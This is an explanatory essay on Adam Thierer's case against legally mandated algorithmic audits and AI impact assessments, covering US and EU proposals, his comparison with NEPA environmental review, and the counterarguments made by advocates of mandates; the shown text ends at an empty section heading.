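# Adam Thierer's critique of mandatory algorithmic audits and AI impact assessments

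## What algorithmic audits and impact assessments are, and who proposed requiring them

Companies and public bodies use automated systems to screen job applicants, approve loans, set insurance prices and decide what people see online. An algorithmic audit examines such a system against stated criteria, such as accuracy, bias, safety or security. An impact assessment is a written study of the system's possible effects on people. The system's developer or user usually writes it, often before launch. Many organisations do both voluntarily. Since 2019 legislators in the United States, and later in the European Union, have proposed requiring such reviews by law. In July 2022 the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that audits and assessments are useful when companies adopt them voluntarily but harmful when governments require them.

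### The two tools

Hiring software shows the difference. Suppose a retailer buys a program that scores job applications and passes the best to a manager. An auditor would test the program. She might run 1,000 past applications from men and 1,000 from women through it and count how many reach the manager. If 400 men and 280 women get through, women pass at 70 percent of the men's rate, below the four-fifths threshold that US employment regulators have long used as a warning sign. She could also submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, or check whether high scorers turned out to be good employees. Another auditor with the same data could repeat these tests.

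An assessor would write a document explaining why the retailer wants the scoring program and what data the vendor used to train it. The document would also identify who the program could disadvantage, such as applicants who left work for several years to raise children, and what the retailer will do for them, such as letting a rejected applicant ask for a person to review the application. Some entries would rest on test results and others on judgment, such as whether the retailer needs a scoring program at all.

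Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, report a similar distinction from two British organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, in which an auditor examines how a system functions and whether its description is accurate. Auditing is narrower and better developed than impact assessment, and people often confuse the two. Sloane and Moss (2023), in *Assessing the Assessment*, call them complementary and argue that they produce different forms of accountability. Thierer (2023), in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, mostly treats them together, as reviews of how well a system fits "various ethical values or other commitments".

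*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) sorts audits into three classes according to who conducts them. In a first-party, or internal, audit, a company's own staff examine the system it builds or uses. In a second-party audit, a consultancy that the company pays does so. A third-party audit comes from someone independent of the company, such as a journalist or an academic who sends in test applications. Insiders can see the code and the data but have a reason to be lenient, while outsiders are more independent but lack that access. The profession was barely formed when the three researchers surveyed it. "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point," Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, told them. Critics use the term "audit-washing" for a company's use of a weak or unclear audit to appear accountable. The AI Now Institute, which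 wants stronger regulation of the industry, warns that audits may entrench the power of technology companies, which are already taking the lead in auditing.

Reviews also differ in timing. The vendor could test the hiring program before selling it, or the retailer could examine it after a year of real applicants. An early review can prevent harm but has to rely on predictions and old data. A later review can study actual outcomes, but by then some applicants have already missed out on jobs. Lawyers call reviews and legal rules ex ante if they apply before a product is released or causes harm, and ex post if they apply afterwards. A duty to assess the program before launch is an ex ante rule, while a rejected applicant who sues for discrimination is seeking an ex post remedy. The scholarly proposals tend to favour the ex ante approach. Selbst's *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact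 Assessments* analyses a scheme that would require a system's creator to assess its potential social harms before putting it to use, and to keep documentation for later accountability and policymaking. Selbst accepts that firms would keep much discretion, because only they have the necessary information.

Rules about audits can be hard law, meaning binding statutes, regulations and court-made rules, or soft law, meaning standards, codes and frameworks that guide conduct without being legally binding. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is soft law, so a company may ignore it without penalty. The retailer might order the same audit because a professional code recommends it or because a statute requires it, and Thierer objects only to the legal requirement.

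### The proposals

The first bill Thierer discusses is the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, an updated version of a bill Democrats introduced in 2019. The sponsors revised it after talking to dozens of experts and advocacy groups, partly to clarify which algorithms and companies it covered, according to Rep. Yvette Clarke's office (*Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022*, 2022).

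The bill applied to larger companies that deploy an "augmented critical decision process" (Neil Chilson and Thierer, *The Coming Onslaught of Algorithmic Fairness Regulations*, Federalist Society, 2022). This is a procedure that relies on an automated system for a decision with serious effects on someone's life. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group that supports the bill, lists education, employment, housing, health care, finances and legal services among the fields the latest version covers. A large retailer that uses hiring software would therefore have to assess it.

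Companies would have reported their assessments to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, and a new Bureau of Technology inside the FTC would have overseen the process. Companies would also have had to "attempt to eliminate or mitigate" likely material harms with legal or similarly significant effects on consumers. A company that tried in earnest and failed would not obviously have broken this requirement. None of the duties that Thierer describes would have required a company to get the FTC's consent before a launch.

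Both versions of the 2022 bill died in committee. LegiScan (2022), a service that tracks legislation, lists ten sponsors for the Senate version and forty for the House version, all Democrats. The sponsors most recently reintroduced the bill in 2025, in the Senate in June and in the House in September, and LegiScan lists both new bills as pending in committee. Clarke also has a related bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*, with a section on evaluations before deployment and impact assessments after it.

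The *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), a bipartisan general privacy bill, came closer to passing. Section 207 included two duties concerning algorithms.

One was a yearly impact assessment, required only of "large data holders". These were companies with annual revenue of at least $250 million, data on more than 5 million people or devices, and sensitive data on more than 200,000. They had to assess only algorithms that posed a "consequential risk of harm". For each, the company had to describe the algorithm's design, purpose, data and outputs, assess whether the algorithm was necessary and proportionate to its purpose, and explain how the company would mitigate potential harms. The bill named several of these harms, including harms to minors, harms in access to housing, jobs or credit, and unequal effects by race, sex or party registration.

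The other duty, a design evaluation, applied to much smaller companies as well. Any covered company that knowingly developed an algorithm for consequential decisions about people had to evaluate the algorithm's design, structure and inputs before deploying it, regardless of the company's revenue. The bill exempted small businesses, with average revenue of up to $41 million, from some provisions, but not from section 207. Thierer's summary of the bill covers the yearly assessment but omits this duty, which is odd, since a review that even a start-up must finish before launch is much closer to what worries him.

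A company had 30 days after completing an assessment or design evaluation to send it to the FTC. No provision made the company wait for a reply, so it could launch the day after finishing the evaluation. Thierer often warns of veto points, steps in a process at which someone can stop or delay a project, but the algorithm provisions gave the FTC none before launch. The filing did carry some legal risk, because the FTC could use its contents to enforce the Act, including the ban on discriminatory uses of data. Publishing a summary was optional.

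The bill would largely not have covered the retailer's hiring program, because its definition of covered data excluded information that a prospective employer collects from job applicants and uses solely for hiring. Section 207 lists access to employment among the harms to consider, but it would have been more relevant to something like a website that decides which users see a job advertisement.

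The final text did not require an outside auditor either. An earlier version, summarised by the law firm DLA Piper (2022), called on companies to use an "external, independent auditor or researcher" for these reviews, but the version that the House committee reported in December 2022 has no such clause. It kept a different kind of audit, in which a large data holder's own privacy officer had to check every two years that the company's policies and practices complied with the Act. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, criticise algorithmic accountability policy in general for neglecting the role that third parties play in other fields, and the change to this bill is a fair example of that neglect. Thierer writes of "algorithmic auditing requirements" in both American bills, but the two sponsors' texts chiefly required companies to assess themselves.

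The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the privacy bill 53 to 2 on 20 July 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022). It never became law. A successor, the *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024*, also had a section on civil rights and algorithms. The United States still has no general federal privacy law, as Modern Action, a site that helps people write to Congress, notes.

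The European Union went further with the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. Under that draft, before selling a high-risk system, a category that included hiring software, a company had to complete a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the law's requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. For most uses on the draft's high-risk list, the company could do the check itself, without official approval; for some products, an outside body had to do it. The EU adopted a revised version in 2024. Mökander, Juneja and Watson (2022) compared the draft with the Algorithmic Accountability Act and thought the drafters of each could learn from the other. They judged the American bill, on the whole, a pragmatic way to balance benefits and risks.

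Some scholars looked to stricter models than either American bill. Thierer cites a report from the research institute Data & Society as an example of work that looks to the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the 1969 law that requires environmental impact statements for major federal actions. He regards that law as a cautionary tale. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up*, which introduces the report, argues that industry alone should not design the methods of auditing and assessment. Chilson and Thierer also attack proposals for formal certification, which they call a "permission slip" approach because officials would decide which systems may reach the market. That description fits a licensing scheme but not the Algorithmic Accountability Act or section 207, so Thierer's case against those two has to rest on how agencies might come to enforce them. He acknowledges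 this uncertainty, writing, "The full scope of this sort of mandate remains to be seen."

### Thierer and his publications

Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a nonprofit policy research organisation in Washington, and previously worked at the Mercatus Center, the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer (2023) describes a choice between two defaults. The precautionary principle presumes that a new system is harmful until it is proven safe. "Permissionless innovation", which he favours, leaves people mostly free to build and launch systems while the law deals with harms as they appear. He writes that some ex ante rules may become necessary, but that governments should first use the remedies they already have.

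Thierer made his argument about audits in several places. On 12 July 2022 he spoke at a Bipartisan Policy Center event on AI impact assessments, and the next day he published his talking points along with an essay, "Algorithmic Auditing and AI Impact Assessments: The Need for Balance". People sometimes credit the essay to R Street, probably because R Street published a longer version in April 2023 as part of Policy Study No. 283, *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies*. But Thierer's own list of his AI writings gives Medium as the essay's publisher, and the first R Street item on that list dates from February 2023. The list also includes an article in *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, published eight days after the Medium essay, in which he asked why the United States was copying the EU's approach to AI regulation.

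On 23 April 2023 Thierer published "NEPA for AI?" on Medium, with a subtitle that calls mandatory audits and impact assessments a problem. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and internet policy, had asked for public comments on AI accountability, and on 12 June he responded with *Comments of the R Street Institute*. He submitted the study for the record and pointed the agency to the study's pages on auditing. He also argued that no agency could mandate audits or assessments without clear authorization from Congress. One of the filing's headings states his policy advice: "Encourage, but do not force, AI audits and algorithmic impact assessments".

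## Thierer's case against mandates and his voluntary alternative

Thierer made his fullest argument on pages 27 to 33 of the 2023 R Street study, expanding his July 2022 talking points. He begins by noting that companies in other industries already use audits to check their accounts, safety practices and suppliers, and he expects AI developers who do the same to build better products and face fewer lawsuits. He limits his argument to private companies. He thinks government systems, such as software that helps police or judges, need closer oversight because governments can coerce people.

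### Measurement, paperwork and delay

Because people disagree about what counts as harm or fairness, Thierer concludes that auditing an algorithm is unlike auditing a ledger, where the numbers either add up or do not. He writes that no "binary metrics" can establish how much privacy, safety or security a system ought to have. In the hiring example, anyone with the data can confirm that women pass at 70 percent of the men's rate, but the retailer still has to decide whether to equalise the pass rates or to keep a program that picks good employees and accept the gap. Under a mandate, regulators might make that choice for every company.

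This is a reasonable worry about mandates that set a passing score, but voluntary audits face the same disagreement, because a professional body that awards a seal of approval also has to decide what counts as fair. Thierer also advised the NTIA in 2023 that policy should focus on the outcomes of AI systems rather than their design, which would require someone to measure those outcomes.

He also complains that scholars who favour mandates rarely consider the drawbacks. Supporters predict that stricter requirements will give the public more confidence in automated systems. Thierer replies that companies may never develop some of those systems if they face "layers of red tape" first. In July 2022 he mocked the academic picture of mandatory auditing as "a sort of frictionless nirvana". He expects small firms and open-source projects to suffer most. He cites the European Commission's cost estimates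 for the AI Act but offers none for either American bill.

The amount of paperwork would depend on the scheme. Thierer writes that many academics imagine "a formal regulatory certification process", citing Selbst's article on impact assessments. The article is a poor example because the scheme it describes depends on companies' willing cooperation.

Thierer's third objection is that every required review gives opponents of AI a chance to block or slow a product. He borrows the word "vetocracy", which critics use for a political system with so many veto points that little gets built. But a review is a veto point only if someone outside the company can withhold approval or get a court to intervene. Under both American bills, a company could launch without waiting for the FTC.

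Thierer also objects to the delay, writing that society "cannot wait years or even months" for officials to sign off. Developers update some systems weekly or even daily, so an auditor may finish a report on a version that nobody uses any more. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, a 2023 paper by AI researchers, takes environmental impact statements as a model. It also criticises static documents, but proposes that developers keep revising the documentation as the system changes. This would keep it current but require more paperwork.

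Finally, Thierer expects many developers to move abroad if audits become a "compliance nightmare", which he called "global innovation arbitrage" in 2022. He names no developer that has moved to escape an audit requirement, and moving would not always help. The EU AI Act covers foreign companies that sell their systems in the EU, so a developer could avoid the Act's duties only by staying out of the European market. Europeans would then lose access to the product, which is a real harm but not the same as losing an industry.

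### The comparison with environmental review

Thierer's main evidence that mandatory reviews become too burdensome is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). A federal agency that plans a major action likely to harm the environment, such as building a highway, must first study the effects. It publishes a draft environmental impact statement, takes public comments, issues a final statement and then records its decision. The law also covers private projects that need a federal permit.

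Thierer writes that some early environmental impact statements had fewer than 10 pages, while the average now exceeds 600. He adds that they take an average of 4.5 years and that some have taken 17 years or longer. His source is *Why are we so slow today?* (2020), an essay by the economist Eli Dourado for the Center for Growth and Opportunity. Dourado took the figures from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. Thierer repeats them correctly with one exception. He writes that appendices can push the total past 1,000 pages, which understates the burden, because Dourado reports that the appendices alone average more than 1,000 pages.

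The averages overstate how long a typical review takes because a few very long reviews pull them up. The Council's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2017)* (2018) covers 1,161 statements. Half took 3.6 years or less, and a quarter took less than 2.2 years. One took 21 years and another took 25. Dourado found only four that took at least 17 years, or about one in 290. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020) gave both the average and the median in a filing to the Council, but Dourado's essay and Thierer's study give only the average.

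Page counts have the same skew, as the Council on Environmental Quality (2019) found for draft statements and the Council on Environmental Quality (2019) found for appendices:

| Measure | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Years from first notice to decision, 2010–2017 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Years from first notice to decision, 2021–2024 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Pages in a draft statement, 2013–2017 | 586 | 403 |
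| Pages of appendices to a final statement, 2013–2017 | 1,037 | 432 |

Thierer also cites a 2021 R Street Institute study by his colleague Philip Rossetti, which puts the median length at 490 pages in 2016 and 312 in 2019. Rossetti treated the drop as mixed news. Agencies that finished their reviews quickly, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely as others to face lawsuits.

Most federal decisions don't need a full environmental impact statement. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny, in *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*, put the share that do at 1 percent of an estimated 50,000 decisions a year. The rest get a shorter environmental assessment or fall under an exemption for routine actions. The Department of Transportation's assessments took 9.6 months on average in 2021–2023. But an assessment can still be long. Dourado mentions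 a 505-page draft for an underground passenger line between Washington and Baltimore.

Analysts also dispute how much delay NEPA causes. The Council's timelines include pauses for other reasons, such as a loss of funding. A review for the Center for Progressive Reform concludes that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. The Institute for Progress replies that NEPA's defenders rely on Forest Service data, which do not represent clean energy projects. The Council's breakdown by agency gives that reply some support, since Forest Service statements took an average of 3.35 years and Federal Highway Administration statements took 7.3.

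In June 2023, after Thierer's study came out, Congress set a two-year deadline for full environmental impact statements and limited them to 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects. The Council on Environmental Quality had recommended the same lengths for years, with little effect. Under the new limits, statements on energy projects have become modestly shorter, though 35 percent still exceed 300 pages, according to the Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA insights* (2026). In its *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), the Council reports that agencies took a median of 2.2 years to produce the final statements they issued in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019. It cautions that the data cannot yet show how much the deadline contributed.

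The Supreme Court then made these statements harder to challenge. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. An appeals court had thrown out the federal approval, partly because the agency had not fully studied the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The justices reversed without dissent. They held that the agency did not have to study those separate projects, and told judges to defer to agencies on how much detail a statement needs.

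Lawsuits are central to the comparison because they explain how NEPA reviews grew. The law lists only five things an impact statement must contain. Dourado explains that opponents of a project sued over what the agency had left out, and that judges who agreed halted the project until the agency added it. Agencies protected themselves by writing longer statements.

Neither American AI bill copied that process. Opponents could not have asked a judge to stop a launch because a company's assessment was too thin, so the 4.5-year average is almost no help in estimating how long those assessments would have taken. Thierer's comparison is sound in one respect, since NEPA shows that a short list of required contents can grow into hundreds of pages once courts start enforcing it. If a state let people sue to suspend a hiring program over an inadequate assessment, the vendor's lawyers would have the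 same reason to pad the document.

Dourado points out that an agency can find enormous environmental harm and still go ahead. He would replace the paperwork with strict, mandatory limits on the harm itself. For AI, the equivalent might be a ban on discriminatory results with no required assessment, which is closer to the existing laws Thierer relies on than to the bills he opposes.

### Political pressure

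Thierer's sixth objection is about speech. He fears that whichever party is in power would stretch the meaning of words such as "safety" and "nondiscrimination" and use mandatory audits to make companies change what people see. Republicans and Democrats both accuse technology companies of rigging their algorithms to censor them.

Thierer's precedent is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters "in the public interest". The agency wrote to stations, asking about their programming and hinting at changes, a practice that became known as "regulation by raised eyebrow". The FCC could thus influence what stations broadcast without the First Amendment lawsuits that would have followed an attempt to revoke a licence.

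Those hints worked because the FCC could threaten a station's licence. The FTC would have had no such power under either bill, and an assessment of loan software would give officials little influence over speech. The privacy bill could have given them more, though, because its list of harms included unequal effects by party registration. A social media company might have had to tell the FTC whether its ranking of posts affected Republicans and Democrats differently, and the agency could then have sent a letter criticizing the results.

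Events in 2026 made the general fear more credible. Early in June President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which AI companies would give the government access to their top models before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Both were available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Thierer told Politico, in an article which the R Street Institute reposted as *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), that the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". He objected that "politically unfavored actors" could suddenly have to pull their models from the global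 market, and called the government's plan to vet advanced models "not voluntary at all".

The White House has also moved closer to the federal staff who test AI models at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small Commerce Department unit. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some critics fear that the White House could mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Thierer worries instead that officials will bully companies, but both fears are about politicians controlling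 the tests. Others think the arrangement could bring the center more prominence and money.

The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, and the companies had agreed to federal testing voluntarily, so none of this came from an audit mandate. The events support Thierer's view that officials will use whatever leverage they have, but don't show that avoiding mandates keeps companies safe. A law that specified what auditors may test and let companies appeal to a judge might protect them better than an informal arrangement.

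### The voluntary programme

Thierer would keep audits but let companies decide whether to do them. His alternative builds on the work of professional bodies, such as the engineers' association IEEE and the International Organization for Standardization, which already publish ethical standards for AI. He also proposes training and certifying "chief ethical officers", much as a privacy association now certifies privacy professionals. The retailer in the hiring example might appoint one to decide which standards its program should meet.

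That officer could then use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which organises the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The retailer would put someone in charge, list the groups of applicants the program could disadvantage, measure how often each group passes, and fix the problems it found. Thierer likes the framework because NIST developed it with companies and other interested groups, and because each organisation can adapt it.

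Internal auditors would check the results. Large companies already employ them to look for financial and operational risks, and Thierer expects more companies to have them check for AI risks too, if only to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Companies could also hire a specialist firm such as O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing.

A company that did well could earn a seal of approval. Thierer's models include the Kitemark, which the British standards body has awarded since 1903. EqualAI, a nonprofit, has been developing a badge for responsible AI with the World Economic Forum. Thierer thinks there are already too many competing efforts and would like some to merge, because they could confuse people just as four rival film-rating systems would. The government's job would be to bring companies and critics together to keep revising the standards.

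Existing law would deal with companies that broke their promises or caused harm. The FTC can act against deceptive claims, so a vendor that falsely advertised its hiring program as free of bias could face an investigation. Other agencies can order recalls. Thierer cites the February 2023 recall of Tesla's self-driving software, which required the company to update more than 300,000 cars. Courts would handle liability for more serious or unforeseen harms.

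These remedies suit cars better than hiring software, because a crash is obvious, while a rejected applicant may never learn that a program scored the application. Advocates of mandates emphasize this difference. Thierer concedes that some ex ante limits may become necessary, but he does not say what evidence would persuade him that they are needed.

Thierer's later comments on a Senate bill suggest which rules he would accept. In July 2024 Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed the VET AI Act, which would have directed NIST to write voluntary guidelines for AI audits and for certifying outside auditors. In the R Street Institute's *The Hickenlooper AI Auditing Bill*, Thierer wrote that the bill "wisely does not mandate AI auditing". But he worried that NIST and the NTIA could turn voluntary guidance into "backdoor AI regulation", because officials can pressure companies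 without passing any rules, so the voluntary approach he favours also carries the risk he sees in mandates.

Hickenlooper gave Thierer some reason for caution. *Auditors would verify risk management claims of AI companies*, from Hickenlooper's office, said independent checks would become more essential as Congress moved to regulate AI. The senator also sponsored a stricter bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, under which companies could be fined for failing to follow NIST's testing plans for the most consequential systems. The R Street Institute's *Sen. Klobuchar pushes risk-based AI rules at hearing on economic growth* reports that Thierer suggested at a congressional hearing narrowing the bill's definition of high-impact systems or relying on voluntary standards, though he preferred to leave the matter to existing agencies and courts.

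He was less accommodating towards the states. In early 2025 he testified against bills in Virginia, Nebraska and Connecticut that would have required impact assessments for high-risk AI systems. Thierer (2022) lists this testimony along with a filing on a "learning period moratorium", a temporary halt to new AI regulation.

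## The case for mandatory audits and its answers to Thierer

Advocates of mandates start with the people an AI system judges. A retailer can choose its hiring program and drop it if it picks bad employees, but a rejected applicant cannot. Oduro, Singh and Metcalf (2023), in *Response to the NTIA's Request for Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, argue on behalf of Data & Society that people cannot protect themselves without a "statutory right to inspect those systems and demand changes". They want the law to require public documentation, impact assessments and a means of redress.

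Advocates mostly answer arguments like Thierer's without naming him. The closest thing to a direct reply came from the NTIA, which received his filing along with more than 1,400 other comments.

### The NTIA's answer

*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), whose principal author was the law professor Ellen Goodman, sets out the agency's conclusions. A footnote cites the R Street filing in a list of commenters who thought voluntary audits would be enough, alongside the US Chamber of Commerce and OpenAI. The agency disagreed and advised that future federal policy should not "lean entirely on purely voluntary best practices".

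Its sixth recommendation was that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems "as needed" and inspect such systems themselves. High-risk systems are those likely to harm people's rights or safety. Some would need evaluations before and after release. Agencies could use their existing powers, though some might need new ones. This is a partial concession to Thierer's point that an agency cannot order audits without authority from Congress.

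The NTIA did not propose mandatory certification of all AI systems, which Goodman calls impractical. Goodman also accepts that licensing before release could protect established companies from new competitors. The NTIA's recommendation is much narrower than the regime Thierer warns about, although "as needed" leaves agencies a lot of discretion. It was also not binding, because the NTIA only advises. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation objected that American businesses would have to spend money on auditors and lawyers when it should go to developers and engineers.

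In his filing, Thierer argues against mandates by quoting a 2022 paper in which Goodman and Julia Tréhu wrote that the basic components of "this still nascent field" needed working through before audits could reliably address harms. He concludes that the government should encourage experiments rather than dictate a design. Goodman concludes that it should help to write standards and train auditors, and start requiring evaluations where the risks are highest. Both considered auditing immature, but they disagree about whether it would mature without legal requirements.

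### Why advocates distrust voluntary audits

A company that commissions a voluntary audit chooses the auditor, what the auditor examines and what the public sees. The vendor of the hiring program could ask a consultancy to compare the program's results for men and women but not for older and younger applicants. The vendor could then advertise a good result or withhold a bad one.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* describes complaints of this kind against two vendors of hiring software. HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, and critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and putting the report behind a nondisclosure agreement. Another vendor, pymetrics, paid academics to audit its software and marketed the study as a "third-party audit", although several of its own employees were co-authors. The team did publish its full methods and results, which few auditors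 do. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, and only four supplied any audit results.

Thierer names Cathy O'Neil's firm as one that companies could hire voluntarily. O'Neil, its chief executive, told the researchers that audits "won't happen until there's the right leverage", which could come from regulators, lawsuits or the risk to a company's reputation. She thought only reputational risk was working at the time, and only sometimes. O'Neil would profit from a mandate, but she has also seen how companies behave without one.

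*AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a German Marshall Fund paper by Goodman and Tréhu, explains that a weak audit can be worse than none because it gives the public false assurance and gives the company an excuse for the harm the audit was supposed to reduce. Their main example is Facebook, now Meta, which commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and campaigners. The audit team, led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, reported in July 2020 that some of Facebook's decisions about President Trump's posts were "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more of the team's proposals but not "every change they call for".

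That audit was independent, critical and public, though it mostly covered company policies rather than algorithms. Its weakness was that nobody could make Facebook act on its findings. Auditors often have this problem. In the *Who Audits the Auditors?* survey, 80 percent of auditors had recommended changes that the audited company did not make.

Another of Goodman and Tréhu's examples is a problem for both sides. When the FTC settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to hire an outside assessor. Google submitted one of these assessments, which suggested perfect compliance even though courts had ruled against several of its services during the same period. Requiring the assessment was not enough to make it rigorous. Goodman and Tréhu point out that these assessors measure a company against its own goals, not an outside standard. The example is also a problem for Thierer because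 he relies on the FTC to catch companies that break their promises, and the agency's own tool for doing so worked badly here.

### Access for outsiders

Raji and colleagues conclude that the law should provide for investigators who are independent of the company being audited. Journalists, academics and campaigners uncovered many of the best-known algorithmic failures, and their work led to lawsuits, product recalls and redesigns. NIST tested facial recognition software for years but measured how accuracy differed between demographic groups only after Gender Shades, an outside audit, had exposed the problem. It found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Thierer admires NIST's cooperative approach, but in this case a capable agency missed a serious fault until outsiders pointed it out.

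Company auditors also tend to look for the problems that customers care about. A firm that sells policing software listens to police departments, while the residents the software affects are not its customers. Even when staff find a problem, managers may not want to hear about it. Raji and colleagues cite reports that Facebook suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

They want lawmakers to decide who gets audited and for what, who chooses and pays the auditor, what access and legal protection the auditor has, which professional standards apply, and what must happen after an audit. They doubt that audits alone will make anyone accountable, and they would not be satisfied with a mandate that only requires companies to audit themselves.

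Access is an obstacle for outside auditors. In the *Who Audits the Auditors?* survey, 58 percent of hired auditors and half of third-party auditors lacked access to the data or technical details they needed, while no in-house auditor did. One journalist who collects data from websites feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law.

Thierer worries that forced access would expose trade secrets. Goodman relays one proposed remedy, in which auditors run specific queries on a system without seeing the underlying data. Thierer could also reply that Congress can protect researchers from prosecution without requiring companies to commission audits. Such protection would help the journalist, but not an auditor who needs the vendor's training data.

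### What auditors themselves want

The same survey is the usual evidence that experts support mandates. The researchers identified 438 people at 189 organisations and received 152 responses. Ninety-five percent of respondents wanted the law to require audits, 53 percent only for high-stakes systems and 42 percent for all systems. Eighty-two percent wanted mandatory disclosure of results, split almost evenly between full disclosure and disclosure of key figures only.

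These opinions come from people with a stake in the answer, because a mandate would bring auditors more business and give advocates a law they had campaigned for. Respondents could choose several roles, and 96 called themselves researchers, 65 advocates and three regulators. Only 56 respondents had ever taken part in an audit, and the survey team warns that the sample may not represent auditors as a whole. The survey is good evidence of agreement within the field, but it cannot show that mandates work.

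Respondents ranked the certification of AI systems that had passed an audit among the bottom three of 13 possible regulatory measures. Thierer expects mandates to lead to formal certification, but these supporters of mandates had little enthusiasm for it.

### Selbst's case for impact assessments

Selbst's argument for required assessments is more modest. One purpose is to make a company think about harm while it can still change the design. Suppose the hiring program's developers notice early that it marks down applicants with gaps in employment, which would hurt mothers returning to work. They can remove that feature in an afternoon. A year after launch, the change would be harder to make because customers may have built their hiring around the program's scores.

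The other purpose is to leave a record. A regulator who had read 200 assessments of hiring programs would know which tests vendors run and which harms they overlook, and could write better rules. Because the scheme relies on firms' cooperation, Selbst expects the profit motive and the fear of lawsuits to make improvements difficult at first, but he thinks the record would be valuable anyway.

The fear of lawsuits is well founded. *Who Audits the Auditors?* cites Whittaker as saying that company lawyers would block internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability". A mandate would stop lawyers from blocking audits, but they could still make the reports vague. Publication might make this worse. BSA, a software industry group that supports mandatory impact assessments, warned the NTIA that companies would search less thoroughly for problems if they had to publish what they found.

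Thierer could fairly ask what a mandate adds if the scheme depends on firms' cooperation, since willing firms would write honest assessments anyway and unwilling ones would do the minimum. The best reply is that unwilling firms would file nothing under a voluntary scheme, whereas a mandate would produce at least a thin assessment that a regulator could question.

Records could also help the courts that Thierer would rely on. Goodman notes that people harmed by an AI system often cannot prove it, or even recognise that a system was involved. Courts can normally order a company to hand over documents only after someone has sued, and a rejected applicant first needs some reason to suspect the program. An audit that showed a large gap between the program's results for men and women could provide that reason.

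### Can auditors measure fairness?

Thierer contrasts algorithms with accounting ledgers. Advocates of mandatory audits reply that financial auditing works because people built standards for it. Farley and Lansang (2025) use financial auditing as a model for auditing AI. Financial auditors also have to make judgments, such as whether a company's estimate of its unpaid bills is reasonable or whether a patent is worth what the company claims. Accounting standards limit that judgment and let another auditor check it.

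Standards for AI would have to change faster than accounting rules. Manheim and co-authors (2025) argue that a growing number of inconsistent standards could do harm, and propose a permanent audit standards board to keep methods up to date. Such a board would answer Thierer's complaint about fast-changing software better than a fixed checklist would. But politicians could pressure the board, as he fears they would any official auditor. A board could also write standards for voluntary audits, so the proposal does not by itself justify a mandate.

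A board cannot settle a disagreement about values by measurement. Reid Blackman, who runs an AI ethics consultancy, pointed out in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that no system can be fair by every metric at once, so somebody has to choose among them. Goodman agrees that technical standards bodies are reluctant to settle such disputes, and says that legislators or regulators have to set the norms. Thierer is right that this choice is political, but employment law already dictates some of these choices, and companies have to comply whether or not anyone audits their software.

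Some audits avoid the problem because they don't require anyone to define fairness. If a vendor advertises that its program predicts which employees will stay for a year, an auditor can compare the predictions with what happened. Goodman puts this kind of check first among the things an audit should cover. Thierer's objection is strong against a law that requires auditors to certify a system as "fair" or "trustworthy", but weak against one that requires them to check a company's claims.

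In 2022, only 7 percent of the auditors surveyed used a standardised framework and set of tools. Respondents split over whether the law should define an audit exactly (47 percent) or only provide standards and guidelines (53 percent). Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing company Parity, feared that a loose requirement would attract sham auditors, while O'Neil feared that legislators would fix too narrow a definition.

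### Who would pay

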